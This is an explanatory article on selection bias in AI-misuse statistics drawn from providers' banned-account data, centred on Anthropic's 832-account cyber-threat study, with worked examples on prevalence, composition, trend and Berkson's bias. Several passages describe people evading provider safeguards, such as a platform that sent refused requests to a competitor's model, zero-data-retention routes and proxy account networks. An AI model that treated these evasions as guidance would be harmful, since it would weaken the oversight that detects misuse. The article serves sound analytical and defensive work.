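# Selection effects in AI misuse statistics drawn from banned accounts

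## Banned-account data and the questions people ask of it

Companies that run AI models forbid uses such as fraud, hacking and covert propaganda, and close the accounts of people they catch. Some of them, including Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini), publish what they find in some form. A banned-account dataset is a set of records of accounts closed for rule-breaking that someone uses to describe misuse.

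A dataset of banned accounts covers the people the company noticed, who may differ from those it missed. Criminologists have long faced the same statistical problem with police records, as have engineers with the spam their filters catch.

Here, a provider is a company that runs an AI model and can see and close the accounts using it. An account is one login, or one customer of the provider's API, which other software uses to send requests to the model. An actor is the person or group behind an account, and may hold many accounts.

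### How a provider comes to ban an account

A ban starts with some sign that an account is breaking the rules, which may come from a classifier, an automated system that scores text or behaviour for signs of a policy violation. Anthropic (2026) says on its Transparency Hub, a page of enforcement figures, that its Safeguards Team builds and runs this kind of detection, and that a violation can lead to a warning, a suspension or a ban. Banned users may appeal.

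Other signs come from people. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes how a lead from WhatsApp resulted in the ban of a network of accounts very likely based in Cambodia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how investigators traced some AI-generated social media posts back to a much larger operation built around a fake think tank. Published research by security firms can also tie an account to a known group. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes accounts whose activity overlapped with groups that Proofpoint and Volexity were already tracking. At least one of the email addresses used for registration had reportedly also sent phishing messages.

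A detection channel is a route by which an account comes to notice. Different channels are more likely to catch different kinds of offenders. WhatsApp's staff might spot a ring that messages strangers on WhatsApp, but they are very unlikely to spot a programmer who writes malware alone.

Most bans probably lead to nothing beyond closing the account. In a few cases, investigators read the account's history, link it to other accounts, try to work out who is behind them and write up the result.

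### Totals, case studies and coded datasets

Public data on banned accounts takes one of three forms, the simplest of which is a total count. Anthropic reports 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026. The grounds for a ban include breaches of its terms of service and of its rules on which countries may use Claude, so the total covers every sort of rule-breaking and is not a count of criminals. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) gives a running count of networks instead, with more than 40 disrupted and reported between February 2024 and October 2025. The two figures can't be used to compare the companies' users, because OpenAI's covers only networks it chose to write about, each possibly with many accounts, while Anthropic's covers every banned account.

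Case-study reports describe particular operations in detail. OpenAI's report on the Cambodian network describes who the operators probably were, how they mixed romance, investment and gambling scams with impersonation of the police, and what they asked ChatGPT to do. Google's reports draw on more than its own user accounts. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) combines observations from Gemini with the group's own research and the work of Mandiant, a Google business that investigates break-ins at other organisations. In one case, APT27, a hacking group linked to China, used Gemini to speed up work on software for managing what was probably a relay network, a chain of devices that hides where an attack comes from.

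A coded dataset sorts many cases into the same set of categories so that they can be counted. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) coded 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, and gave each account a risk score. They found, for example, that 560 of the 832 had used Claude to develop malware, a proportion that could not be worked out from a case study or from the total number of bans.

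### What a provider can see

All three forms rest on access that no outside researcher has. An outside researcher sees only the finished product, such as a phishing email, a piece of malware or a post on X, and must guess how it was made. Google's analysts were in this position with an exploit for a previously unknown flaw in a system administration tool. They had high confidence that an AI model had helped to find and weaponise the flaw, but their evidence was the style of the code, which had many explanatory notes, an invented severity score and textbook formatting. They did not believe that the model was Gemini, so Google had no conversations of its own to check the inference against.

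OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, both probably run from China. OpenAI could see operators write prompts in Simplified Chinese and ask for English comments in which they posed as Americans. One group specified that its political cartoons should show President Trump and leave out Xi Jinping. The other uploaded a document describing its strategy for building social media accounts that would escape detection. OpenAI could also see refused requests, which produce no posts for anyone on X to find. For example, its models refused to write personal attacks on the Chinese dissident Li Ying.

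The strongest reason to take banned-account data seriously is that it is evidence of what real offenders asked for, in their own words. Surveys and laboratory tests can only approximate this.

Account data covers only what happens within the account, however. OpenAI judged from the Cambodian scammers' messages that they may have dealt with hundreds of targets, but it could not verify the losses those messages mentioned, and the total is unknown. Threat actors may also use different AI models at different points in their work, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes, in which case each provider has data on only part of the operation.

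### Who relies on the figures

Providers are the first to use data from their banned accounts. Guru and colleagues write that Anthropic used what it learned from the 832 accounts to update its classifiers to detect the highest-risk actors. The telecommunications company Verizon included some of the same results in its 2026 report on data breaches, so they also reach security teams with no connection to Anthropic. Anthropic is also discussing with MITRE how the catalogue of techniques should change.

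The press picks up individual cases quickly. OpenAI published its findings about the fake think tank on 25 August 2026, and two days later *Fortune* ran *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic says it hopes its cases will also give governments a clearer view of emerging threats. Some disclosure is already legally required, such as the content moderation reports Anthropic files under the European Union's Digital Services Act. Legislators deciding which kind of misuse to tackle first have few sources other than these company disclosures.

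Claims tend to become broader as they are repeated, and sometimes they are broad when first made. The first conclusion in Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the company's short version of the 832-account study, is that malicious actors are using AI in ways that make them more dangerous. Two weeks later, the law firm Mishcon de Reya repeated this almost word for word in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). The conclusion is about malicious actors in general, but the evidence covers only 832 accounts that Anthropic caught and knew enough about to classify. The conclusion may well hold for the wider group, but showing that requires a further argument about the accounts missing from the data.

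### Prevalence, composition and trend

Readers usually want to learn one of three things from the data. The first is prevalence, the share of all accounts, actors or conversations that are malicious. The second is composition, or how malicious activity divides among types such as phishing, malware writing and influence operations. The third is the trend, whether misuse is growing. The data must meet different requirements for each question, so a dataset that is useless for one can be adequate for another.

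In a made-up example, a town's trams carry 10,000 passengers a day, and 400 of them have no ticket. Inspectors work mostly in the daytime, while most fare dodgers ride in the evening.

| | Passengers without a ticket | Caught | Chance of being caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daytime | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Evening | 300 | 30 | 10% |
| Whole day | 400 | 80 | 20% |

The inspectors also fine 5 passengers whose valid passes the card reader failed to recognise, so the day's records hold 85 fines.

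The inclusion probability is the chance that a given offender ends up in the records, which is 50% for a daytime dodger and 10% for an evening one. Recall is the share of all true offenders that the inspectors find, here 80 out of 400, or 20%. The 5 passengers with valid passes are false positives, harmless people wrongly treated as offenders. Treating the 80 dodgers caught as representative of all 400 would be an example of selection bias, the error that arises when the cases observed differ systematically from those not observed. Daytime riders make up 62.5% of the dodgers caught but only 25% of all dodgers.

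For AI accounts, unlike in the tram example, inclusion probability and recall can differ, because a provider may catch an account and still leave it out of the dataset. Anthropic banned some accounts but knew too little about them to include them among the 832.

Prevalence is the most demanding of the three questions. To recover the true number of fare dodgers from the fines, one has to subtract the false positives and divide by recall:

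(85 − 5) ÷ 0.20 = 400

Dividing 400 by the 10,000 passengers gives the correct prevalence, 4%. Dividing fines by passengers gives 0.85%, less than a quarter of the true rate. To estimate prevalence from a provider's figures, readers would therefore also need the number of mistaken bans, the recall of its detection and the total number of accounts. Anthropic reports its figure of 11.4 million on its page without any of these.

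The appeal figures on the same page give only a hint of how many bans were mistaken. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in those six months and overturned 42,000 bans. That is about 11% of appeals and 0.4% of bans, but neither percentage is the share of bans that were wrong. Innocent users have more reason to appeal than a fraudster with spare accounts, so 11% is too high as a guide to all bans. Some innocent users will leave without appealing, so 0.4% looks too low. Recall, the share of malicious accounts that a provider bans, is even harder to estimate because nobody has a list of the ones it missed.

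Estimating composition is less demanding in one respect, because recall can be low as long as it is equally low for every type. If the inspectors had caught 20% of dodgers in both the daytime and the evening, they would have recorded 20 and 60, and the daytime share would have been the correct 25%. The shares are biased when some types are more likely to be included than others, and detection channels make such differences likely.

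In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent the US clearing house for child abuse material 12,614 reports based on hash matching, which compares an uploaded file with the digital fingerprints of known images. It sent 2,018 based on a classifier that looks for material nobody has catalogued before. This roughly six-to-one ratio reflects both what users uploaded and how easily each kind is found, and matching a copy against a list is far easier than recognising something new. The ratio therefore can't show that users uploaded six times as many known images as new ones.

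Case studies cannot show the mix of misuse types, because they are not chosen to be representative. Anthropic says the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it had identified. A count of the report's influence operations and fraud cases would therefore reflect what its editors found interesting.

Trend has a requirement of its own, which is that the inclusion probability stay the same over time. It need not be high. Inspectors who caught one dodger in ten every year would still measure growth correctly. Suppose instead that the tram company moves most of its inspectors to the evening, where they now catch 120 of the 300 dodgers, while the daytime catch falls to 10 of 100. The total caught rises from 80 to 130, although the number of people riding without a ticket has not changed. In general,

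growth in recorded cases = growth in true cases × growth in recall

and here that is 1.625 = 1 × 1.625. The records would suggest that fare dodging had grown by more than half and had moved into the night.

Trend claims attract more attention than other claims based on banned accounts. Guru and colleagues found that the share of actors with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of their study year to 56% in the second. They take this as a sign that attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, but grant that better detection may have contributed. Readers cannot tell from the two percentages how much it contributed.

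## Working out what a published figure counts

A malicious actor can drop out of a provider's data at many points. The actor may use another company's model, or leave no record the provider can read. If there is a readable record, a detection channel still has to flag it and someone has to review it. The provider must then ban the account, know enough about it to categorize it, and choose to publish the case. A published figure covers only the actors who reached a particular stage, so a reader first has to work out which stage that is.

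### The path into a dataset

An actor's inclusion probability is the product of the chances of getting through each stage:

inclusion probability = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆ × p₇

Here p₁ is the chance that an actor uses this provider, p₂ is the chance that an actor who uses it leaves a readable record, and so on through the table below. Each chance applies only to actors who got through all the earlier stages. The table uses invented numbers for 10,000 actors with one account each.

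| Stage | Chance of getting through | Actors remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Actor uses this provider | 50% | 5,000 |
| Activity leaves a readable record | 80% | 4,000 |
| A detection channel flags it | 25% | 1,000 |
| Someone reviews it | 50% | 500 |
| The provider bans the account | 80% | 400 |
| The record is detailed enough to code | 50% | 200 |
| The provider publishes the case | 50% | 100 |

Multiplied together, the chances show that only 1% of the actors reach the published data, even though at least a quarter of those reaching each stage pass it. An account is already on the provider's system, so its inclusion probability leaves out p₁ and is 2%.

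Differences between actors multiply in the same way. Suppose detection flags one kind of actor twice as often as another, and the first kind is also 1.5 times as likely to leave a detailed record. The first kind is then three times as likely to appear in the data, which distorts any shares calculated from the data.

Providers know least about the first two stages. Mishcon de Reya pointed out that more sophisticated attackers may choose open-source models or other companies' products to avoid Anthropic's monitoring. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a similar case, a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers in countries where Claude is not available. The platform reached Claude through a service with zero data retention, which hid the content of its requests. Anthropic came across it in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application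 for research on altering the chikungunya virus. The developers later built a fallback that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse. If the fallback had existed from the start, Anthropic might never have had a blocked request to investigate.

The detection stage has several parallel channels. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes two, the company's own detection systems and reports from users. Tips from outside organisations are another. Anthropic learned of two of the nine influence operations in the September report through tips, one from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, and one from OpenAI, which had seen banned users returning to its own platform. Anthropic found the other seven through its own detection and investigations.

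OpenAI's July 2026 report on Cambodian scammers followed a lead from WhatsApp. OpenAI doesn't say what WhatsApp had noticed, but each company saw a different part of the scam. The scammers used ChatGPT to write and translate messages, which they then sent to targets on WhatsApp and Telegram. A request to translate a romantic message looks harmless on its own, so a classifier that reads only ChatGPT conversations could easily miss it. If a similar ring had avoided WhatsApp, OpenAI would have had to find it some other way, so the mix of scams in OpenAI's reports depends partly on which companies send it leads.

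Some accounts are banned without a review of how they were used. Anthropic says it often removes accounts tied to Chinese reseller networks through its general measures against account abuse. These bans may not require anyone to look at what the customer was doing. Each one counts toward the ban total but is unlikely to produce a record that anyone could categorize.

The official reason for a ban can also hide what the account was doing. The September report includes two cases in which researchers used Claude for work on venoms and toxins that could have both medical and harmful uses. Anthropic's biological classifier let most of this work through by design, and the company eventually banned the accounts for breaking its rules on supported regions. A table of bans by official reason would list both cases under region evasion, so a count of biological misuse taken from that table would miss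 them.

The last selection step is choosing which cases to publish. Anthropic's September cases, which the company calls untypical, show the effect of this choice. The biology chapter describes five cases of concern, but it also mentions a separate 30-day sweep of activity linked to adversarial state institutions. That sweep found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Someone who read only the five cases would get a very different idea of what such institutions use Claude for.

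### What the 832-account study measured

The 832 accounts in the study by Guru and colleagues had passed the first six stages. Anthropic had found them through automated safeguards and its investigators' work. Guru and colleagues selected them for their detail from a larger group that Anthropic had investigated and banned, but do not say how many accounts they left out.

For each account, the team produced a written summary of the activity, extracted the techniques it described, and matched them to entries in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. This gave 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and all 14 of the catalogue's tactics, which are broad goals such as getting into a network or avoiding detection.

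An observation in this study is a technique described in a summary, not an attack or a conversation. Accounts average about 16.7 observations, close to the median of 16 distinct techniques per account. This suggests that the study counts each technique about once per account, however often the person asked for help with it. Someone who asked Claude to disguise one malicious file would then count the same as someone who asked every day for months. Any technique a summary left out is also missing from the dataset.

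Three shares from the study get most of the attention:

- 560 accounts, or 67.3%, used Claude to develop malware.
- 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement, which means moving between machines inside a network that the attacker has already broken into.
- 80% misused Claude Code, a version of Claude that can write and run software for the user.

One account can fall into all three groups, so the shares do not add up to 100%.

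Selecting accounts for their detail could have raised all three figures. This is an inference, because the study does not compare the 832 accounts with those it left out. The share using Claude Code seems most susceptible to this effect, because a coding tool tends to leave a long record of commands, files and error messages, while a short chat may leave only a few lines. The malware share could also be too high, because working malicious code is much easier to match to a catalogue entry than a vague question about a target.

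The effect on the share of accounts showing lateral movement is harder to judge. Attackers usually move through a network late in an operation, so longer records are more likely to include it, and selecting for detail should raise the share. Earlier stages of selection could lower it if the most capable intruders avoid Claude or hide what they are doing. The median of 16 techniques per account is the figure most likely to be too high, because selecting for detail excludes thin records, which cannot contain many techniques.

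These effects may be small. Most people banned for hacking probably did write malicious code, and a coding tool is the obvious way to do it. Anthropic could check the Claude Code share fairly easily, since it presumably knows which product each banned account used, even when it knows little else about the account.

The study's risk score needs the same scrutiny. It runs from 0 to 100 and adds together three signals: the actor's threat profile, how much the model contributed to the harm requested, and the observed or potential impact. Guru and colleagues didn't use the more traditional method of multiplying the signals because it would give a score of zero to an account with no known victim, and they wanted such an account to remain visible. They say the score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack would succeed.

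The risk rating depends partly on Anthropic's own safety classifiers. Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), a data breach report that drew on eleven months of the same data, lists the number of detection hits among the signals behind the rating. The classifiers can thus influence both which accounts enter the dataset and how dangerous those accounts appear. The study's figure of 56% of actors at medium risk or higher in the second half of the year therefore depends partly on what the classifiers respond to. "Medium or higher" also sounds more alarming than it should, because nearly everyone in that group was at medium risk. Fewer than 1% of the actors in Verizon's version of the data had a high or critical rating.

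### The 67% headline

The study came out on 3 June 2026. The next day, *67% of Banned Accounts Used AI for Cyberattacks, Says Anthropic* (Jengar, 2026) reported that 67% of the accounts Anthropic banned for policy violations over the year had used AI to prepare cyberattacks. The article gives the correct counts, 560 out of 832, but applies the percentage to the wrong group.

Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts from July to December 2025, a period entirely within the study year. The figure comes from the company's January 2026 transparency page, as cited in *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, a post on a site for software developers. If the headline were right, about 970,000 of those accounts would have been used to prepare cyberattacks. The study's 832 accounts come from a full year, yet they equal less than 0.06% of the bans in those six months.

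The headline also gets the numerator wrong. Anthropic had banned all 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity, so by definition all of them were involved in it. The 67%, or 560 accounts, refers to one kind of activity, developing malware. Anthropic's summary of the study may have contributed to the confusion, since it presents those 560 accounts as an example of people preparing for a cyberattack.

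The correct percentage for the headline is unknown, because calculating it requires a count of all Anthropic's bans for cyber misuse, including cases with too little detail to code. The ban totals are also hard to use as denominators, because they may not cover the same kinds of bans. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), which gives 690,000 bans for the first half of 2025, describes enforcement of the usage policy only. *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), which gives the 11.4 million for the first half of 2026, adds the terms of service and the rules on supported regions. If the count widened too, the later total includes many accounts that weren't used to do anything harmful with the model. Dividing cyber cases by that total would make them look rarer than they are among accounts banned for misuse.

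Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* reported the same 67.3% but avoided the mistake by quoting Anthropic's statement that the 832 cases were "just a subset" of the accounts it had banned. An accurate one-sentence version would be: "Of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity and knew enough about to analyse, 67% had used Claude to develop malware."

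### Accounts, actors, conversations or harm

Even with the right denominator, a percentage depends on what counts as one case. Accounts are the easiest unit to count because the provider's systems already list them, but they are a poor guide to how many people are involved because one actor can open thousands.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives an extreme example. Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of another, and Anthropic forbids others to do this with Claude without permission. Some of the labs that did it anyway bought access from proxy networks, which resell Claude through accounts opened under false pretences. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with requests from unrelated customers. If 20,000 of those accounts were added to the 832 in the cyber study, they would make up 96%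 of the combined dataset, and any percentage calculated from it would mostly describe that one network.

When Anthropic closes an account run by a network, the network opens another, which Anthropic may then have to close too. A provider that acts faster will therefore record more bans, even if the number of actors stays the same.

Two influence operations in Anthropic's September report show that the number of accounts is a poor measure of an operation's size. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts and produced at least 300 false news stories. A French advertising agency used one account to help run about 70 fake news sites, which published at least 8,913 articles. The Bangladeshi operation was 29 times as large as the French one by number of accounts, the same size by number of actors, and far smaller by number of published articles.

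One account can also serve many people. In one of the biology cases, a reseller shared an account among more than a dozen unrelated customers, who together exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer used it for about an hour to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. If the dataset has one row per account, this account's row combines the virus research with the other customers' activity, which may have been innocent.

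Some actors have no account of their own. A French-speaking hacktivist spent a month attacking European political parties, media outlets and think tanks using only stolen API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's software to the provider. The hacktivist's requests were mixed in with those of the keys' owners. In a dataset of accounts, the activity would appear under the victims' accounts, if it appeared at all.

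Counting actors deals with some of these problems, but investigators first have to work out which accounts belong together. Anthropic linked the distillation accounts to particular labs using IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. Accounts with no visible link are counted as separate actors, so a more thorough search for links can lower the count. It is unclear how much linking took place in the cyber study. Verizon describes its 793 records as "unique threat actors", while Guru and colleagues use "accounts" and "actors" interchangeably for their 832. If a few actors held several accounts each, the share of actors who developed malware could differ from the published share of accounts that did.

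It can also be unclear who the actor is. OpenAI treats the Cambodian network as one operation and does not publish the number of accounts. Some users kept records of workers' debts and disciplinary fines, and some conversations mentioned detention and attempts to escape. OpenAI says it cannot determine each person's circumstances, but some users may have been trafficked and forced to work there. If so, counting every user as a separate criminal would overstate the number of criminals and hide some of the victims.

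Conversations are a better unit for measuring how much of a model's use is malicious, but a conversation can look innocent when the operation around it is not. In April 2026, Anthropic found that a Chinese app studio was using Claude to play thousands of invented people on dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. The instructions to the model looked like those for an ordinary role-playing product, and no single exchange revealed the deception or how the studio made money from it. A reviewer who judged each conversation separately could have passed nearly all of them.

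The same case shows how far the choice of unit can change a figure. Anthropic's counts of personas, people and messages cover two weeks.

| What one counts | Number |
|---|---|
| Operators | 1 |
| Dating apps | more than 20 |
| AI personas | more than 4,700 |
| People who talked to them | at least 25,000 |
| Messages handled by Claude | about 2.36 million |

Each of the five numbers is a reasonable answer to some question. A company planning its enforcement might want the number of operators, while a consumer protection agency would care more about the 25,000 people. None of the numbers measures how much money users lost.

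Readers usually want to know about harm, which is the hardest thing to count from account data. Verizon could compare account data with harm because it also collects records of real breaches. Phishing made up 44% of the techniques for breaking into a network that actors in the Anthropic data had sought help with. But in Verizon's own records, phishing's share of the ways attackers got in had barely moved for several years. Verizon tentatively suggests that AI may not be making phishing more successful against the organisations it covers, though its data excludes fraud against individuals. Someone counting only requests for help with phishing would have expected a much bigger change.

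People who repeat such figures often skip this distinction. OECD's *AI-Driven Cyberattacks Escalate, Lowering Barriers for Hackers* (2026) is an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents. Its summary is AI-generated and does not represent the organisation's official views. The summary cites the 832 accounts as evidence of "a surge in AI-assisted cyberattacks", and says the shift has disrupted critical infrastructure and contributed to major hacks, especially of cryptocurrency businesses. Guru and colleagues counted accounts and the techniques their users sought help with. They did not measure the number of attacks or the damage they caused.

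## Working out how missing accounts distort the picture

During the Second World War, Abraham Wald studied aircraft damage for the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University. According to W. Allen Wallis, who led the group, Wald had counts of the hits on each part of the planes that returned from combat, and wanted to estimate the probability that a hit on that part would destroy a plane (quoted in Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians*, 2020). Wallis also wrote that the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most hits (quoted in the online discussion *Did the Center for Naval Analysis recommend that the damaged areas be reinforced?*). This would have been a mistake, because a part with few hits on the returning planes may be one where a hit is usually fatal. Statisticians call this error survivorship bias, which arises when people study only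 the cases that survived some danger and forget the ones that did not.

The Center for Naval Analyses published Wald's wartime memoranda as *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980). By then, analysts had applied the method to data from the Korean and Vietnam Wars. The popular story about the work is less reliable. Apart from the memoranda, the American Mathematical Society's *The Legend of Abraham Wald* finds only two short mentions of the work, both in Wallis's memoir.

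In an invented example, 100 planes take one hit each, half of them in the engine and half in the fuselage.

| Place of the hit | Planes hit | Returned | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Fuselage | 50 | 45 | 5 |

Across all the planes, half the holes are in the fuselage and half are in the engine. But 82% of the holes in the returning planes are in the fuselage, while 89% of those in the wrecks are in the engine.

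Banned accounts correspond to the planes that were shot down in Wald's analysis. The provider's records of banned accounts cover the people it caught and omit those whose misuse went undetected. An analyst who works only from those records will therefore overestimate how common any behaviour is that tends to get people banned, and underestimate behaviour associated with staying unnoticed. Wald also had an advantage over a provider, since the military knew how many planes were missing from his data.

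### The odds rule

The size of the distortion depends on a single ratio. Suppose a provider has N malicious accounts and a share s of them show some behaviour. Let a be the inclusion probability of an account that shows the behaviour, and b the inclusion probability of one that doesn't. On average, the dataset will contain N × s × a accounts with the behaviour and N × (1 − s) × b without it. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives

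observed odds = [s ÷ (1 − s)] × [a ÷ b]

The odds of a behaviour are the number of accounts that show it divided by the number that don't. If s is the true share of accounts that show it, the true odds are s ÷ (1 − s). The observed odds equal the true odds times the ratio of the inclusion probability for accounts that show the behaviour to that for accounts that don't.

The formula no longer contains N or the overall level of detection. A provider that catches 50% of one group and 10% of another gets the same distorted shares as one that catches 1% and 0.2%. The same rule applies to the wrecks in the example. The true odds of an engine hit were 1 to 1, and a plane hit in the engine was eight times as likely to become a wreck, so the odds among the wrecks were 8 to 1.

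The rule can also be used backwards, to get the true odds from the observed ones. In the study by Guru and colleagues, 54 accounts (6.5%) had lateral movement and 778 did not, so the observed odds are 54 ÷ 778, or 0.069. If accounts with lateral movement were a fifth as likely as others to enter the dataset, the true odds would be 0.069 ÷ 0.2, or about 0.35, and the true share would be 0.35 ÷ 1.35, or about 26%. If they were five times as likely to enter, the true share would be about 1.4%.

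The next table applies the same calculation to the study's best-known figure, the share of accounts that used Claude to develop malware. The ratios are invented because nobody has measured the real ones.

| Chance of entering the dataset, compared with other accounts | True share with lateral movement | True share developing malware |
|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 25.8% | 91.1% |
| Half | 12.2% | 80.5% |
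| The same | 6.5% | 67.3% |
| Twice | 3.4% | 50.7% |
| Five times | 1.4% | 29.2% |

An ordinary margin of error does not account for any of this. For 54 accounts out of 832, it runs from roughly 5% to 8%, but that range covers only chance variation in a random sample, and these accounts were not a random sample.

Readers who can't estimate the ratio can still work out how extreme it would have to be to overturn a claim. The claim that most malicious cyber accounts on Claude develop malware would be false if malware developers were a little more than twice as likely as others to enter the dataset. That is quite possible, because working malicious code is easy to recognise and classify. The claim that only a minority use Claude for lateral movement is much harder to overturn, because those accounts would have to be less than a fourteenth as likely as others to enter the dataset.

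### Which way the ratio goes

There are reasonable arguments for a ratio above or below 1. Mishcon de Reya concludes that the data "likely understates" what the most capable attackers are doing, because they may avoid Claude. That implies a ratio below 1. Guru and colleagues write that the highest-risk actors are not always the loudest or most prolific, and often look ordinary in the type and number of techniques they use. Detection that responds mainly to volume would tend to miss such actors, which also suggests a ratio below 1.

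Some gaps in the study might have the same cause. Guru and colleagues note that several techniques common in real attacks, such as targeting the login systems of corporate networks and cloud infrastructure, are rarer in their data than expected. Attackers may not want an AI model's help with these, or they may get it from another model. They may also ask Claude without Anthropic noticing. All three explanations would produce the same low count.

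On the other hand, investigators have limited time and tend to spend it on serious cases. Accounts with lateral movement averaged a risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole dataset, and Anthropic has updated its classifiers with high-risk actors in mind. A long intrusion also gives a classifier more chances to flag it and leaves the detailed record that the study required. Victims and security firms may also investigate the break-in and share what they find.

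Whether the ratio is above or below 1 probably depends on the population. It seems more likely to be above 1 among malicious accounts on Claude whose activity Anthropic can read, because of the preference for detailed records. It could easily be below 1 among all attackers who use any AI model, because people who never open a Claude account cannot appear in the data.

### When a ban cuts the record short

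A ban also cuts an account's record short, so analysts see the late stages of an attack less often than the early ones. In another invented example, 1,000 operations plan to use the model for the same five stages, and each faces a 30% chance of a ban at every stage.

| Stage | Operations still active | Banned at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 300 |
| 2 | 700 | 210 |
| 3 | 490 | 147 |
| 4 | 343 | 103 |
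| 5 | 240 | 72 |

Only 24% of the operations are still visible at the fifth stage (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.24). The distortion in a banned-account dataset can be larger, because 168 operations finish all five stages without a ban and never enter the dataset. The other 832 are banned, a total that matches the size of Anthropic's study by coincidence. Only 72 of the banned accounts, or 8.7%, show any activity from the fifth stage. If the provider later caught the other 168 as well, the share would rise to 24%. Although every actor intended to use AI late in the attack, an analyst could conclude from the records in either case that few do.

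Guru and colleagues found that lateral movement made up 0.7% of all observations, while damaging a network and stealing data from it each made up 2.8%. They suggest that attackers use models mostly to prepare, and less once they are inside a network. But if bans come quickly enough, truncation alone could produce similar numbers.

Some evidence suggests that early bans do not explain the whole pattern. The study also found that 55.9% of the accounts had sought help with collecting data from a compromised machine, which normally happens late in an attack. If bans had stopped most operations early, such requests should be rare too. This evidence is weaker than it looks, however, because an actor can ask on the first day for a program that will collect data weeks later. The catalogue of techniques classifies requests by their purpose, regardless of when the actor makes them.

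Bans are more likely to cut short the record of a slow operation than a fast one. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes a breach of an enterprise software company in which only hours passed between the first access and the bulk theft of data. In another case, the attackers went from one stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A ban the next day would not cut short the record of operations this fast. The slower operations may include careful espionage that goes on for months.

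Bans can also split one operation across several records. If a banned actor returns with a new account, one record may contain the preparation and another the lateral movement. The share of accounts with lateral movement will then be lower than the share of actors who used it.

The finding that most use comes early in an attack may well be correct, but the dataset can't show how lopsided the pattern is. Anthropic could reduce the uncertainty by publishing how long each account was active before its ban. If lateral movement were just as rare among the accounts that lasted longest, bans cutting activity short would be a poor explanation for its rarity.

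### Why skill may look less important than it is

Selection can distort the relationship between two traits as well as the share of accounts that have one of them. This matters for one of the study's more surprising results. Guru and colleagues removed technical skill from their risk score, to avoid comparing it with itself, and found that skill had a correlation of r = 0.28 with the rest of the score, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Skill explains only about 8% of the variation in the remaining score. They take this to mean that the actors who gain most from AI are not necessarily the most skilled.

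In 1946 the statistician Joseph Berkson described a problem with hospital records that also applies to data on banned accounts. Two diseases that are unrelated in the general population can appear related among hospital patients, because either disease can bring a person to hospital. This effect, known as Berkson's bias, can create, weaken or reverse a correlation whenever several signals affect who enters a dataset.

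An account can attract attention and be banned because its user is skilled or because they do something dangerous. Unskilled users who do nothing very dangerous may go unnoticed, so the unskilled users in the dataset will mostly be those who did something alarming. The invented numbers below show how much difference this can make.

| Type of account | All malicious accounts | Chance of entering the dataset | In the dataset |
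|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled and dangerous | 400 | 60% | 240 |
| Skilled, less dangerous | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Unskilled but dangerous | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Unskilled, less dangerous | 400 | 10% | 40 |

Among all accounts, 80% of skilled users and 20% of unskilled users are dangerous, a correlation of 0.60 between skill and danger. In the dataset, the figures are 83% and 56%, and the correlation is 0.27. An analyst using the dataset would find something close to the study's result, even though skill strongly predicts danger in the full population.

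A version of the odds rule covers this case. The odds ratio, a standard measure of how strongly two traits go together, is the odds of danger among skilled users divided by the odds of danger among unskilled users. Here it is 4 ÷ 0.25 = 16 for all accounts. Selection multiplies it by

(chance with both traits × chance with neither) ÷ (chance with skill only × chance with danger only)

which is (0.6 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.24, and 16 × 0.24 gives the 3.84 that an analyst would find in the dataset. If this factor happened to equal 1, selection would leave the odds ratio unchanged. A factor below 1 can arise in more than one way. Investigators may respond to either signal, as in the table, or the actors who are both skilled and dangerous may be the best at escaping notice.

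There is no direct evidence of how large the factor is for Anthropic's accounts. Errors in judging skill would also weaken the correlation, and they seem a real possibility when skill is judged from a summary of what someone did with Claude. The correlation could also come out too high if a vivid summary makes an actor seem both more skilled and more dangerous. The study's explanation, that AI makes skill less important, may be right, but the r of 0.28 is weak support for it because several quite different situations would produce the same number.

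The study's correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score (r = 0.27) has a similar weakness. Selecting for detail excluded many accounts that used only a few techniques, and narrowing the range of one variable usually weakens its correlation with another.

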